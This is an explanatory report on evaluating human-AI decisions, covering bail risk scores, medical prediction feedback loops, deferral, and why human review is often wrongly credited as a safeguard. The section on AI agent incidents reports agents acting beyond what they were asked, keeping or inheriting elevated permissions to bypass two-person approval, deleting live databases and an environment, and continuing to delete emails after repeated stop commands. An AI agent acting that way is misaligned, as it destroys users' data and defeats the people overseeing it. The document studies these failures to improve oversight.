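The method assumes that the score affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge frightened a man into behaving by telling him that his score indicated he was dangerous. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. This is less certain, because the same judge decides cases with and without the score and could gradually learn which factors raise or lower it. She would then decide the cases without a score more as if she had one, and the experiment would understate the score's effect.

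### The Dane County trial

The researchers applied this method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use. It gives each person two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and flags some people as at risk of committing violence. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. Another formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

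The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases:

| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both for bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge released, score recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

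The judge's agreement with the recommendations rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the score influenced her decisions. But her error rate did not improve significantly, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. If they had measured only how often she followed the recommendations, the score would have looked like a modest success.

The trial had no group of cases in which the score decided alone, but its performance can still be narrowed down to a range because most of the relevant outcomes are known. Among the cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail in 195, and the researchers know how those people behaved. In another 89, the judge imposed bail where the score recommended release, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. If more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of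 trouble, following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bails than the judge's decisions did, even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble too.

Using both halves of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bails, with generally no significant difference in bad releases. They conclude that the score alone classifies people worse than the judge. This is well supported for violent crime, where the judge did better even if an unnecessary bail is considered only about a third as bad as a bad release. For new crimes of any kind, the journal version puts the threshold at 1.78 times as bad, so someone who thinks the two mistakes equally bad can't tell from these data which was better.

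The same calculation works for programs that were never in the trial, as long as they can produce a recommendation for each old case. The researchers tried it with Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, and its recommendations were also much harsher than the judge's decisions.

### Could a better score have helped?

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with two years of follow-up. The score again affected decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without bail when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people committed a new crime in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score also made no significant difference to missed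 court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

The researchers suspect two causes. The score did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay it. If so, even a perfect score could have lowered the rate of misbehaviour by only about 5 percentage points compared with releasing everybody.

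This reveals a weakness in the definition of an error. By that definition, the judge is right to require bail from a man who would offend if released, even if he pays, walks out and offends anyway. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, therefore distinguish four types of people by both of their potential outcomes:

- *Safe*: would stay out of trouble with or without bail.
- *Preventable*: would offend only if released without bail.
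- *Hopeless*: would offend either way.
- *Backlash*: would offend only if the judge required bail.

A risk score rates preventable and hopeless cases equally high, although bail helps only in the preventable ones. The proposed *triage score* considers what would happen under each possible decision and how good or bad that would be. The paper provides a way to evaluate decisions on this basis, but not a finished score that a court could use.

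Considering both outcomes requires stronger assumptions. The Dane County method works even if the judge relies on things the researchers can't see, but here Imai and colleagues have to assume that, among people with the same recorded information, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. They tested the approach in Utah, where this is easier to believe because judges made the first bail decision from a paper file without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officer's account. The assumption would be much harder to defend in a courtroom, where the judge can see whether a defendant is drunk or has brought his family.

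### When a prediction changes the outcome

Hospitals usually know whether a patient died, whatever the staff decided, so in this respect their decisions are easier to evaluate than a court's. But treatment changes the outcome that the program was meant to predict.

Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and 40 of them would in fact die without extra treatment. The staff see the warning and give all 100 the extra treatment, and only 10 die. The program has helped to save 30 lives, but it looks badly wrong because it predicted four times as many deaths as there were, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch it off.

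Retraining could be worse, because the new records contain 100 patients with these symptoms and only 10 deaths. A program that learns from them without taking account of the treatment will estimate such patients' risk of death at 10%. If the staff then stop giving the extra treatment, 40 of the next 100 will die. Retraining on those records would bring the prediction back to 40%, and the cycle could start again.

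How accurate the program looks depends partly on what the staff do. If they ignore its prediction of 40 deaths, 40 patients die and the prediction looks perfect. If they treat a random half of the patients, 25 die. Someone who knew only the predicted and actual numbers of deaths couldn't tell whether the program had exaggerated the risk or the staff had acted on half of its warnings.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though it helped them most because fast-growing tumours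 respond better to radiotherapy.

An example with invented numbers shows why nobody might notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital at first gives them all radiotherapy. Sixty of the patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, and would do so without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy, but only 20 would without it.

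| | Slow-growing: survivors per 100 | Fast-growing: survivors per 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC goes up under the new policy, even though the policy causes 20 more deaths.

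In the earlier example, where staff gave extra treatment to high-risk patients, a falling AUC would have been a good sign. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in simple cases like these, one can tell whether a change in AUC means benefit or harm, but only if one knows whether the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody. They also prove that a model is useless for treatment decisions if its percentages are correct both before and after the hospital starts acting on it. If patients' risk was 40% before the hospital changed their treatment and is still 40% afterwards, the change made no difference to them.

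Measuring deaths is better than measuring accuracy. A hospital could show staff the prediction for a random half of patients and compare deaths in the two halves, much as the clinical trials of AI advice do. It should also record each patient's treatment, so that anyone who retrains the model can estimate the risk with and without that treatment.

### Measuring the wrong outcome

A well-designed trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, so the decision to release someone counts as a success if he offends without being caught. Arrests are a *proxy* for crimes, meaning a measure that stands in for what one cares about.

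*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses a well-known medical example in which a program predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Black and white patients in the United States don't have equal access to health care, and using cost as a proxy introduced racial disparities in who got extra help.

Judging decisions by a proxy can be especially unfair to the person who works with the program. For example, one patient may have cost a hospital $6,000 last year while another, equally ill, cost $3,000 because she struggled to get appointments. The program correctly predicts that the first will cost more again. A nurse who knows why the second patient's costs were low offers her a place in an extra-care scheme. Her decision corrects the program if patients are judged by need, but an evaluation based on cost would count it as a mistake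 because she overruled an accurate prediction.

The decision can also affect the proxy and the real goal in different ways. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling someone in a treatment programme may improve her health and raise the cost of her care. An evaluation based on cost would then count effective care as a bad result.

A review of earlier experiments on how people and AI decide together found that only a small fraction looked at problems of this kind. Most scored the person and the machine against the label in the dataset. That gives the machine an advantage, since its developers trained it to predict exactly that label, while the person may have had a broader goal. Part of the remedy is to check the label. A hospital could have doctors assess the health of a sample of patients directly, then see whether the nurse's overrides still look like mistakes.

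### When a program passes cases to a person

An AI *defers* when it passes a case it is unsure about to a person, as the one Qi and colleagues tested did. Developers usually report the accuracy of the whole system. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues argue in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) that one should instead ask how much difference deferring made.

The effect of deferring to a person is simple to measure if the program's answers are available for the deferred cases too. Suppose a program defers 100 of 1,000 films to a radiologist. She reads 80 of them correctly, and the program would have read 60 correctly. Deferring raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on those films, but raised the accuracy of the whole system by only 2 points, because the other 900 films were unaffected. A manager who saw only the 2-point gain might underestimate how much the radiologist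 helps on the films she reads.

On a set of chest X-rays, the benefit was greatest when the program passed about a fifth of the films to a human, which raised accuracy on those films by about 21 points. The gain was 26 points for male patients. For female patients it was positive but smaller and not statistically significant, so deferral may have helped them by an amount too small or uncertain to detect. Palomba and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that deferral helped men but not women. The hospital would need more films from women to find out whether it helped them.

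If the program's answers for the deferred cases don't exist or its owner won't release them, one can compare cases just below and just above the cutoff for deferral, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose the program rates its own doubt from 0 to 1 and defers every case at 0.7 or above. Cases rated 0.69 and 0.71 should be about equally hard, but the program decides the first and a doctor the second. If 75% of decisions are correct just below the cutoff and 85% just above it, the doctor raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points for cases near the cutoff.

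The method cannot show how much the doctor helps in a case rated 0.95, where the doctor might be much more useful or do no better than the program. It also needs a lot of data because it uses only the cases near the cutoff. In the researchers' tests on real datasets, most results were not statistically significant.

Both methods depend on how people behave when they receive a deferred case. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues missed more of the treatments patients needed when the AI declined to give a prediction than when they worked without AI. A radiologist's answers from an ordinary reading session may not match those she would give if she saw only the films the program had deferred. Palomba and colleagues leave this effect to future work.

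### Will the result hold for other people?

The Dane County result applies to the judges and the score that the trial studied. Whether a program is too harsh or too cautious depends partly on the person it would replace. Utah used the same type of score, but its judges were much harsher. They required cash bail against the score's recommendation in 53% of all cases when they hadn't seen it and 46% when they had, compared with 9% and 7% in Dane County. Replacing the judges with the score would therefore mean more bail in Dane County and much less in Utah.

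The same person may also change over time, partly through learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) draws on research in which people who experienced a task repeatedly made decisions close to what probability theory recommends, while people who only read a description of it did not. Seeing the correct answer after each case helps people judge how far to trust the AI and themselves. An hour-long experiment that never reveals the answers could therefore underestimate how well the same people would do after a year in a workplace that gives them feedback.

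Loss of skill can distort a trial in the opposite direction. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28% to 22% after the AI program was introduced. Suppose that decline was real, and that the same doctors still found adenomas in 28% of patients when they used the program. A trial that switched the program on for a random half of patients would show a 6-point benefit, although patients were no better off than before the program was introduced. Detecting this would require comparing hospitals that adopted the program with hospitals that did not. That design also prevents what doctors learn in one group from affecting their decisions in the other, but it requires a much larger trial.

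Some researchers have recently studied where advice helps instead of whether it helps on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the score, and found that it was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high ratings. This rule would have lowered her error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score.

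In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) propose a more general method. They give each case to at least two people, one with the machine's advice and one without. A model then learns in which kinds of cases people make fewer mistakes with the advice, and the system shows the advice only in those cases.

No one person judges the same case both with and without advice, so the method has to treat users as interchangeable, and the rule it produces suits the average user. Suppose an experienced reader gets 90% of one kind of case right alone and 85% with advice, while a novice goes from 60% to 80%. If the two are equally common, advice raises the average from 75% to 82.5%, so the system will show it to both, even though the experienced reader does worse with it. With enough data on each group, a hospital could learn separate rules for novices and experts.

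In two user studies, the learned rule matched or outperformed letting people choose when to see the advice. Its advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people were less inclined to follow advice that appeared automatically than advice they had asked for. If so, a hospital that tests a program showing advice only on request would need to test it again after making the advice appear automatically.

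## Why do risk assessments go wrong when human review is counted as a safeguard?

Manufacturers and hospitals often have to assess a program's risks before anyone has tested it with the people who will use it. They may know how often the program misses a cancer and roughly how often a radiologist does. To estimate how many cancers the two will miss together, they also need to know how the radiologist reads a film after seeing the program's result. If nobody has measured that, they may be tempted to multiply the two rates.

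### How a safeguard gets credit

The international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A manufacturer estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the manufacturer adds a *risk control* and estimates the *residual risk*, the risk that remains.

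*Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, ranks risk controls. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a protective measure, such as a barrier or an alarm, and then by information, such as a warning or training, as a last resort. An instruction to check every film is only information, but an assessor may treat it as if it were a barrier.

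The manufacturer must also verify that each control works and creates no new risk. Human review does create a new risk, because a reader who can catch the program's misses can also dismiss its correct flags.

### Ten missed cancers

Suppose a program flags 90 of 100 patients who have cancer and misses the other 10, and a reader working alone would miss 20%. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any program.

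| What the assessor assumes | Missed of the 10 the program missed | Missed of the 90 it flagged | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reader, and every flag leads to a scan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The reader's misses are independent of the program's, and she accepts every flag | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The program reassures her, so she misses 70% of what it missed | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| She also dismisses 5% of the correct flags | 7 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

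An assessor who multiplies the two rates assumes that the reader removes 80% of the program's misses, but on the last line the reader increases them by 15%.

If a human reader catches three cases that the program missed, her review does more harm than good once she dismisses more than three (3.3%) of the program's 90 correct flags.

A 70% miss rate is plausible, since the British breast-screening readers who worked with AI prompts missed about 61% of the cancers that the AI missed.

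Reassurance may not be the only reason for the high rate. Cancers the program misses are probably harder to see than most, so the reader might have missed four of the ten even without the program. Reassurance would then account for only three of her seven misses. The hospital could prevent some of those three by changing how the program presents unmarked films, but it might need a different kind of scan to find the other four.

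The reader may still be worth having because she can spare some healthy patients an unnecessary scan. A program that flags 90 of 100 cancers might also flag 90 of 900 healthy patients. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, as in the earlier example, she makes up for the extra 1.5 misses by preventing about 29 unnecessary scans. But an assessor who counts her as a safeguard against missed cancers is still wrong, because she increases their number.

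### Independence, attention, time and authority

The estimate of two missed cancers depends first on *independence*, meaning that the reader is no more likely to miss a cancer when the program has missed it. Assessors can wrongly assume independence again with every extra check. A second reader with the same 20% miss rate appears to reduce the misses to 0.4, but she may add very little if she already knows that the program and the first reader found nothing.

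The estimate also assumes that the reader pays full attention. If she skims 40% of the unmarked films and misses every cancer on them, her miss rate for unmarked films is 0.4 + 0.6 × 20%, or 52%. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* describes American guidance that includes a heavy workload and low confidence in one's own ability among the reasons people trust such software too much.

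*Time* is easy to overlook because the 20% figure usually comes from readers working at their normal pace. But a hospital may buy the program so that each radiologist can report more films, which leaves her less time per film to catch the program's mistakes.

Finally, the reader needs the *authority* to act, and her action has to take effect. A radiologist who spots a cancer can't help the patient if a colleague has to approve the scan and refuses. Small failures also add up. If she has a 90% chance of looking properly, then of recognising the cancer, then of responding in time and then of getting the scan, she will get the scan for only 66% of the cancers.

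Counting on the reader can also lead designers to build a worse program. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people may defer too much to machines while designers rely too much on people for safety. Suppose a hospital will accept five missed cancers in 100. A designer who assumes the reader catches 80% of the program's misses could reduce false alarms by letting the program miss 20 cancers, expecting the reader to miss only four of them. If the reader instead misses 70% of them, 14 cancers will go undetected. Uber's engineers made a similar choice when they left emergency braking to the test driver.

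### Five types of failure

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways that a human-in-the-loop system can fail into five types:

- *Machine*: the program gives a biased or wrong answer, or meets a kind of input that nobody expected.
- *Workflow*: the person has too little time or power, or learns about the problem too late.
- *Interface*: the screen is confusing or incomplete, or nobody has trained the person to interpret it.
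- *Person*: she is tired, overloaded, biased or afraid to object.
- *Outside pressure*: the law, the employer or the public expects something unreasonable of her.

An assessor who lists "user error" as a single hazard covers only the person's failures. Chiodo and colleagues mention two guns that got past a sports stadium's automated scanning system, which someone blamed on "human error". They argue that properly fitting the technology and staff together can prevent such failures.

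The three human-in-the-loop setups have different weak points. In trivial monitoring, where the person can only stop the process or let it continue, she is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage. Her presence can also hide the fact that the workflow gives her no real power to intervene.

With an endpoint action, the safeguard depends on one choice the user makes at the end. A confusing screen or a late notification can ruin that choice, and no later check will correct it. If the program shows a radiologist three draft reports that all omit the finding that matters, choosing carefully among them won't help.

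Extensive interaction with the machine gives the user more chances to catch a mistake, but it can fail in more complicated ways. Roles may become unclear, the machine may adapt to the user in ways nobody intended, and a long exchange can tire the user.

These links between setups and failures are predictions. Chiodo and colleagues developed the five types from ethics consultations with startups between 2020 and 2022, then compared them with published research. They did not measure how often each setup fails, so an assessor can use the types to look for missing hazards but not to quantify them.

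### Incidents with AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents have to deal with actions as well as answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 ways the interaction between people and agents broke down. They divided the incidents by the user's level of involvement. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

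| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| They couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| They couldn't see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| They couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| It went beyond what they had asked for | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
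| They saw the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| They tried to stop it or hand over to a person, and failed | 25 | 17 |
| They couldn't undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Its behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 |
| It kept or extended permissions meant for something else | 16 | 28 |
| They became unhealthily dependent on it | 49 | 5 |

(Some incidents involved more than one failure.)

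All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so keeping the user closely involved doesn't rule any of them out. But the two groups don't separate incidents with an approval step from those without one, because the high-autonomy group includes users who approved the agent's proposals.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways approval steps fail. The agent may skip the step, or the step may be missing for the one operation that matters. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration, and there was no approval step to stop it. People may also approve requests without reading them.

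An agent can inherit the approver's authority. Amazon's Kiro coding agent received an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An assessor who had counted the two approvals as independent checks would have overestimated the protection, because the agent could bypass both.

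When a system acts quickly, it can matter a lot whether a person is in the loop or on the loop, even if the public blames people about equally in the two roles. A Cursor coding agent deleted the company PocketOS's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Someone who had to approve the deletion could have refused, but someone watching with a stop button would probably have been too slow.

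A stop button may not work either. A director at Meta used her phone to tell an OpenClaw agent several times to stop deleting her emails, but it kept going. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

The databases can show how review fails, but not how common each failure is, because journalists report dramatic incidents more readily than minor ones. They also can't show how often review succeeds, because an approver who refuses a dangerous deletion usually leaves no incident to report. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, so some of the differences between the groups may reflect newer products.

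Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they wrongly excluded about 230 in total. None of the 23 needed a new category. But most of the incidents used to develop the categories involved low autonomy, so a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

### When the operator is also the signal

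A radiologist can be tired without affecting the program's reading of a film, but the user of a brain-computer interface is the patient, the operator and the source of the signal, so tiredness can disrupt both the command and the user's attempt to correct it.

Suppose the user of a brain-computer interface is tired 20% of the time. The decoder misreads 30% of commands when he is tired and 5% when he is rested, or 10% on average. A confirmation step that also relies on his brain activity misses wrong commands at the same rates. An assessor who multiplies the averages expects 1% of commands to go wrong and get through. The true figure is 0.2 × 30% × 30% + 0.8 × 5% × 5%, or 2%, because tiredness makes both errors more likely, even if they are independent within each state. A confirmation that doesn't depend on his brain activity, such as a blink detected by a camera, might share fewer of these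 failures.

Formal risk assessments of brain-computer interfaces have been rare. In *The Risks Associated with the Use of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, King, Read and Salmon found only one study that used a risk assessment method. Most articles relied on discussion and opinion.

King, Read and Salmon (2023), in *Identifying risk controls for future advanced brain-computer interfaces*, therefore assessed a future implant over its whole life. They used *work domain analysis*, which maps a system's purposes, the functions that serve them and the things that carry out those functions. Ten experts helped validate the map. The researchers then considered what would happen if people performed each function badly or not at all.

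The analysis identified 18 broad kinds of risk. The most worrying included inadequate regulation and inadequate training for users and clinicians. This kind of analysis can uncover problems that an assessor would miss by looking only at the moment when the arm moves. For example, a user may fail to stop the arm because nobody taught him how, or because the company that trained him has closed.

A second analysis, *Prospectively identifying risks and controls for advanced brain-computer interfaces* (King, Read and Salmon), identified more than 800 risks and 600 controls. One of the most serious was that an implant could send wrong signals to safety-critical technology. Long lists like these help designers decide what to investigate, but they contain no measured error rates, and the system they describe doesn't exist yet.

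Existing methods may also fit BCIs poorly. *Human factors engineering*, the study of how to design systems around people's abilities, has mostly dealt with visible behaviour, according to *Human Factors in Brain–Computer Interfaces*. An observer can't see when a BCI user imagines the wrong movement.

The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs recommends describing every alert and when the user receives it. Fierce Biotech's *FDA finalizes 'leapfrog' guidance on use of thought-controlled tech in paralysis patients* reports that the agency also wants manufacturers to consider how users might misinterpret information from a device, and to study devices in people's homes. Home studies matter because a user who corrects the arm easily in a quiet laboratory may struggle with a television on and a child in the room.

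### What do the standards ask about the user?

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which includes unintended uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Professionals' behaviour counts too. If radiologists predictably skim unmarked films, a manufacturer can't dismiss the problem by telling them in the manual to read every film carefully.

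But ISO sets no acceptable level of risk, and the standard doesn't cover decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure. A risk can therefore go unmanaged when the manufacturer counts a careful radiologist's review as a safeguard without controlling how many films she reads, while the hospital sets her workload and assumes that the manufacturer has already dealt with the risk.

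In the final draft of its guidance for devices that use machine learning, ISO (2026) describes human oversight as critical to their safe use. It recommends that the risk team include people who understand usability and the clinical workflow. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, so it doesn't cover a program that uses a language model to draft reports.

The published version covers overtrust and sets out six levels of autonomy, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF adds that manufacturers can learn from the guidance what to worry about, but rarely how much or how to measure it. A manufacturer could list overtrust as a hazard, name training as the control and still not know whether readers fail to catch 20% or 70% of the cases the program misses. A separate standard on the usability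 of such devices is still in development, according to Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*.

*Human reliability analysis* does put numbers on human error. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power stations. One of its best-known methods, THERP, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983, has formulas for checks that are not independent. If a second person would fail with probability *N* on her own, her chance of failing after the first person has failed is:

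| Dependence | Formula | Chance of failure if *N* = 20% | Cancers missed of the program's 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 20% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 31% | 3.1 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 60% | 6 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

The seven misses in the cancer example fall between high and complete dependence. Swain and Guttmann designed these formulas for human tasks, so applying them to a program and a reader goes beyond their original use. They are still a useful warning, because an assessor who writes down 20% has assumed zero dependence, whether or not she realises it.

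Another method, HEART, adjusts a basic error rate for bad working conditions. Under this method, a shortage of time for finding and correcting errors can multiply the rate by up to 11. If an assessor thinks half of that effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, and a 2% error rate becomes 12%. But assessors may disagree about how much of the effect applies. Neither method can show how a particular group of radiologists will respond to a particular program.

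Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must consider foreseeable misuse and the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of users, and test the system against measures they define in advance. Article 9 does not expressly require them to measure what share of the system's errors a human overseer catches, and it sets no minimum share. A provider could therefore test the program thoroughly but describe the human oversight without testing it.

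### The case for human review

People can catch errors that nobody anticipated and that designers therefore couldn't build specific checks for. A radiologist may notice that a film belongs to another patient, or that a new scanner has produced an artefact which the program classifies as healthy tissue.

Software errors can also affect many patients at once. Suppose a faulty update makes the program in the cancer example miss 60 of 100 cancers. If the reader also misses 70% of those and dismisses 5% of the 40 correct flags, she reduces the number of missed cancers from 60 to 44. When the program was working normally, she increased it from 10 to 11.5. She would therefore reduce missed cancers overall if the program were faulty more than about 9% of the time.

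She could prevent more harm by getting the program stopped. If she notices several obvious misses in one morning and the hospital switches it off, she protects patients whose films she will never see. Counting only the errors she corrects in individual cases would leave out this benefit.

Human review is more effective when reviewers can ask for help. In the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%. With those requests included, junior doctors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 91%. A hospital that gave its junior doctors only "accept" and "reject" buttons would lose some of that protection.

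Review is especially valuable before an irreversible action. If an agent must ask before deleting a database, a refusal does little harm compared with losing the data. Wang and colleagues argue against relying on approval steps to cover every kind of failure, not against the steps themselves.

In some tasks, however, a person's intervention may make things less safe. An article in the library of RAPS, a professional body for people who work in medical regulation, gives the example of an eye surgery robot. The surgeon may be unable to sense or decide quickly enough, so continuous oversight and later review could be safer than direct control. An assessor then shouldn't assume the surgeon will stop a wrong movement, but could count the later reviews as a safeguard against repeats.

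### Testing whether review works

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A hospital could give readers films with known cancers that the program missed, along with the program's usual output. Testing readers on ordinary cancers without the program would only reproduce the 20% figure.

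Suppose readers catch 18 of 60 planted misses, a rate of 30% with a 95% interval from about 20% to 43%. A cautious assessor would use the lower end and assume that eight of the program's ten misses remain. Even readers who catch all 30 planted errors in a test could still miss up to about 10% in the long run.

The hospital also needs to know how often readers dismiss correct flags. In the cancer example, review does more harm than good if that rate is above 3.3%. Estimating a rate of 5% precisely enough to distinguish it from 3.3% would take about 630 flagged cancers. A small test can show that readers catch some errors, but not whether they reduce the total number of errors.

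Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which may be subtler than the extreme doses in the intensive-care study. Planting errors too often can make reviewers more alert than usual. The hospital must use fictional patient records and withdraw each planted film before anyone acts on it, or the test could cause harm.

Override rates are easier to collect, and they can put useful bounds on the reviewer's performance if the hospital knows how often the program is wrong. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrides 1%, she corrects at most a fifth of its errors. If she overrides 20%, she rejects a right answer in at least 15 of every 100 cases. An override rate close to the program's error rate is less informative, because she may be overriding the wrong cases. The error rate may also be uncertain, since hospitals often don't learn what happened to patients whose films both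 she and the program cleared.

Time per case can show that a review was too fast to be careful. If a radiologist clears 200 unmarked films in an hour, she spends an average of 18 seconds on each. An average can hide faster reading of some films, so the hospital should look separately at marked and unmarked films and at the end of long shifts. A long reading time is weaker evidence, because she may have answered the phone with the film still open. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will just wait before they click.

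Hospitals and companies should also test whether a refusal takes effect. They can run a drill in which someone uses their normal device to try to stop an agent, and measure how much the agent does before it stops. Wang and colleagues suggest varying the arrangement while keeping the model and task the same, then checking whether the user could see, stop and undo each failure. This would show what an approval step adds, which can't be learned from the incident databases.

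All these results can go out of date when the software, the staff or the workload changes. Tests with planted errors also can't measure how well people catch problems nobody has anticipated. A hospital may reasonably keep a reviewer to catch such problems, but it can't enter a measured catch rate for them in the risk assessment.
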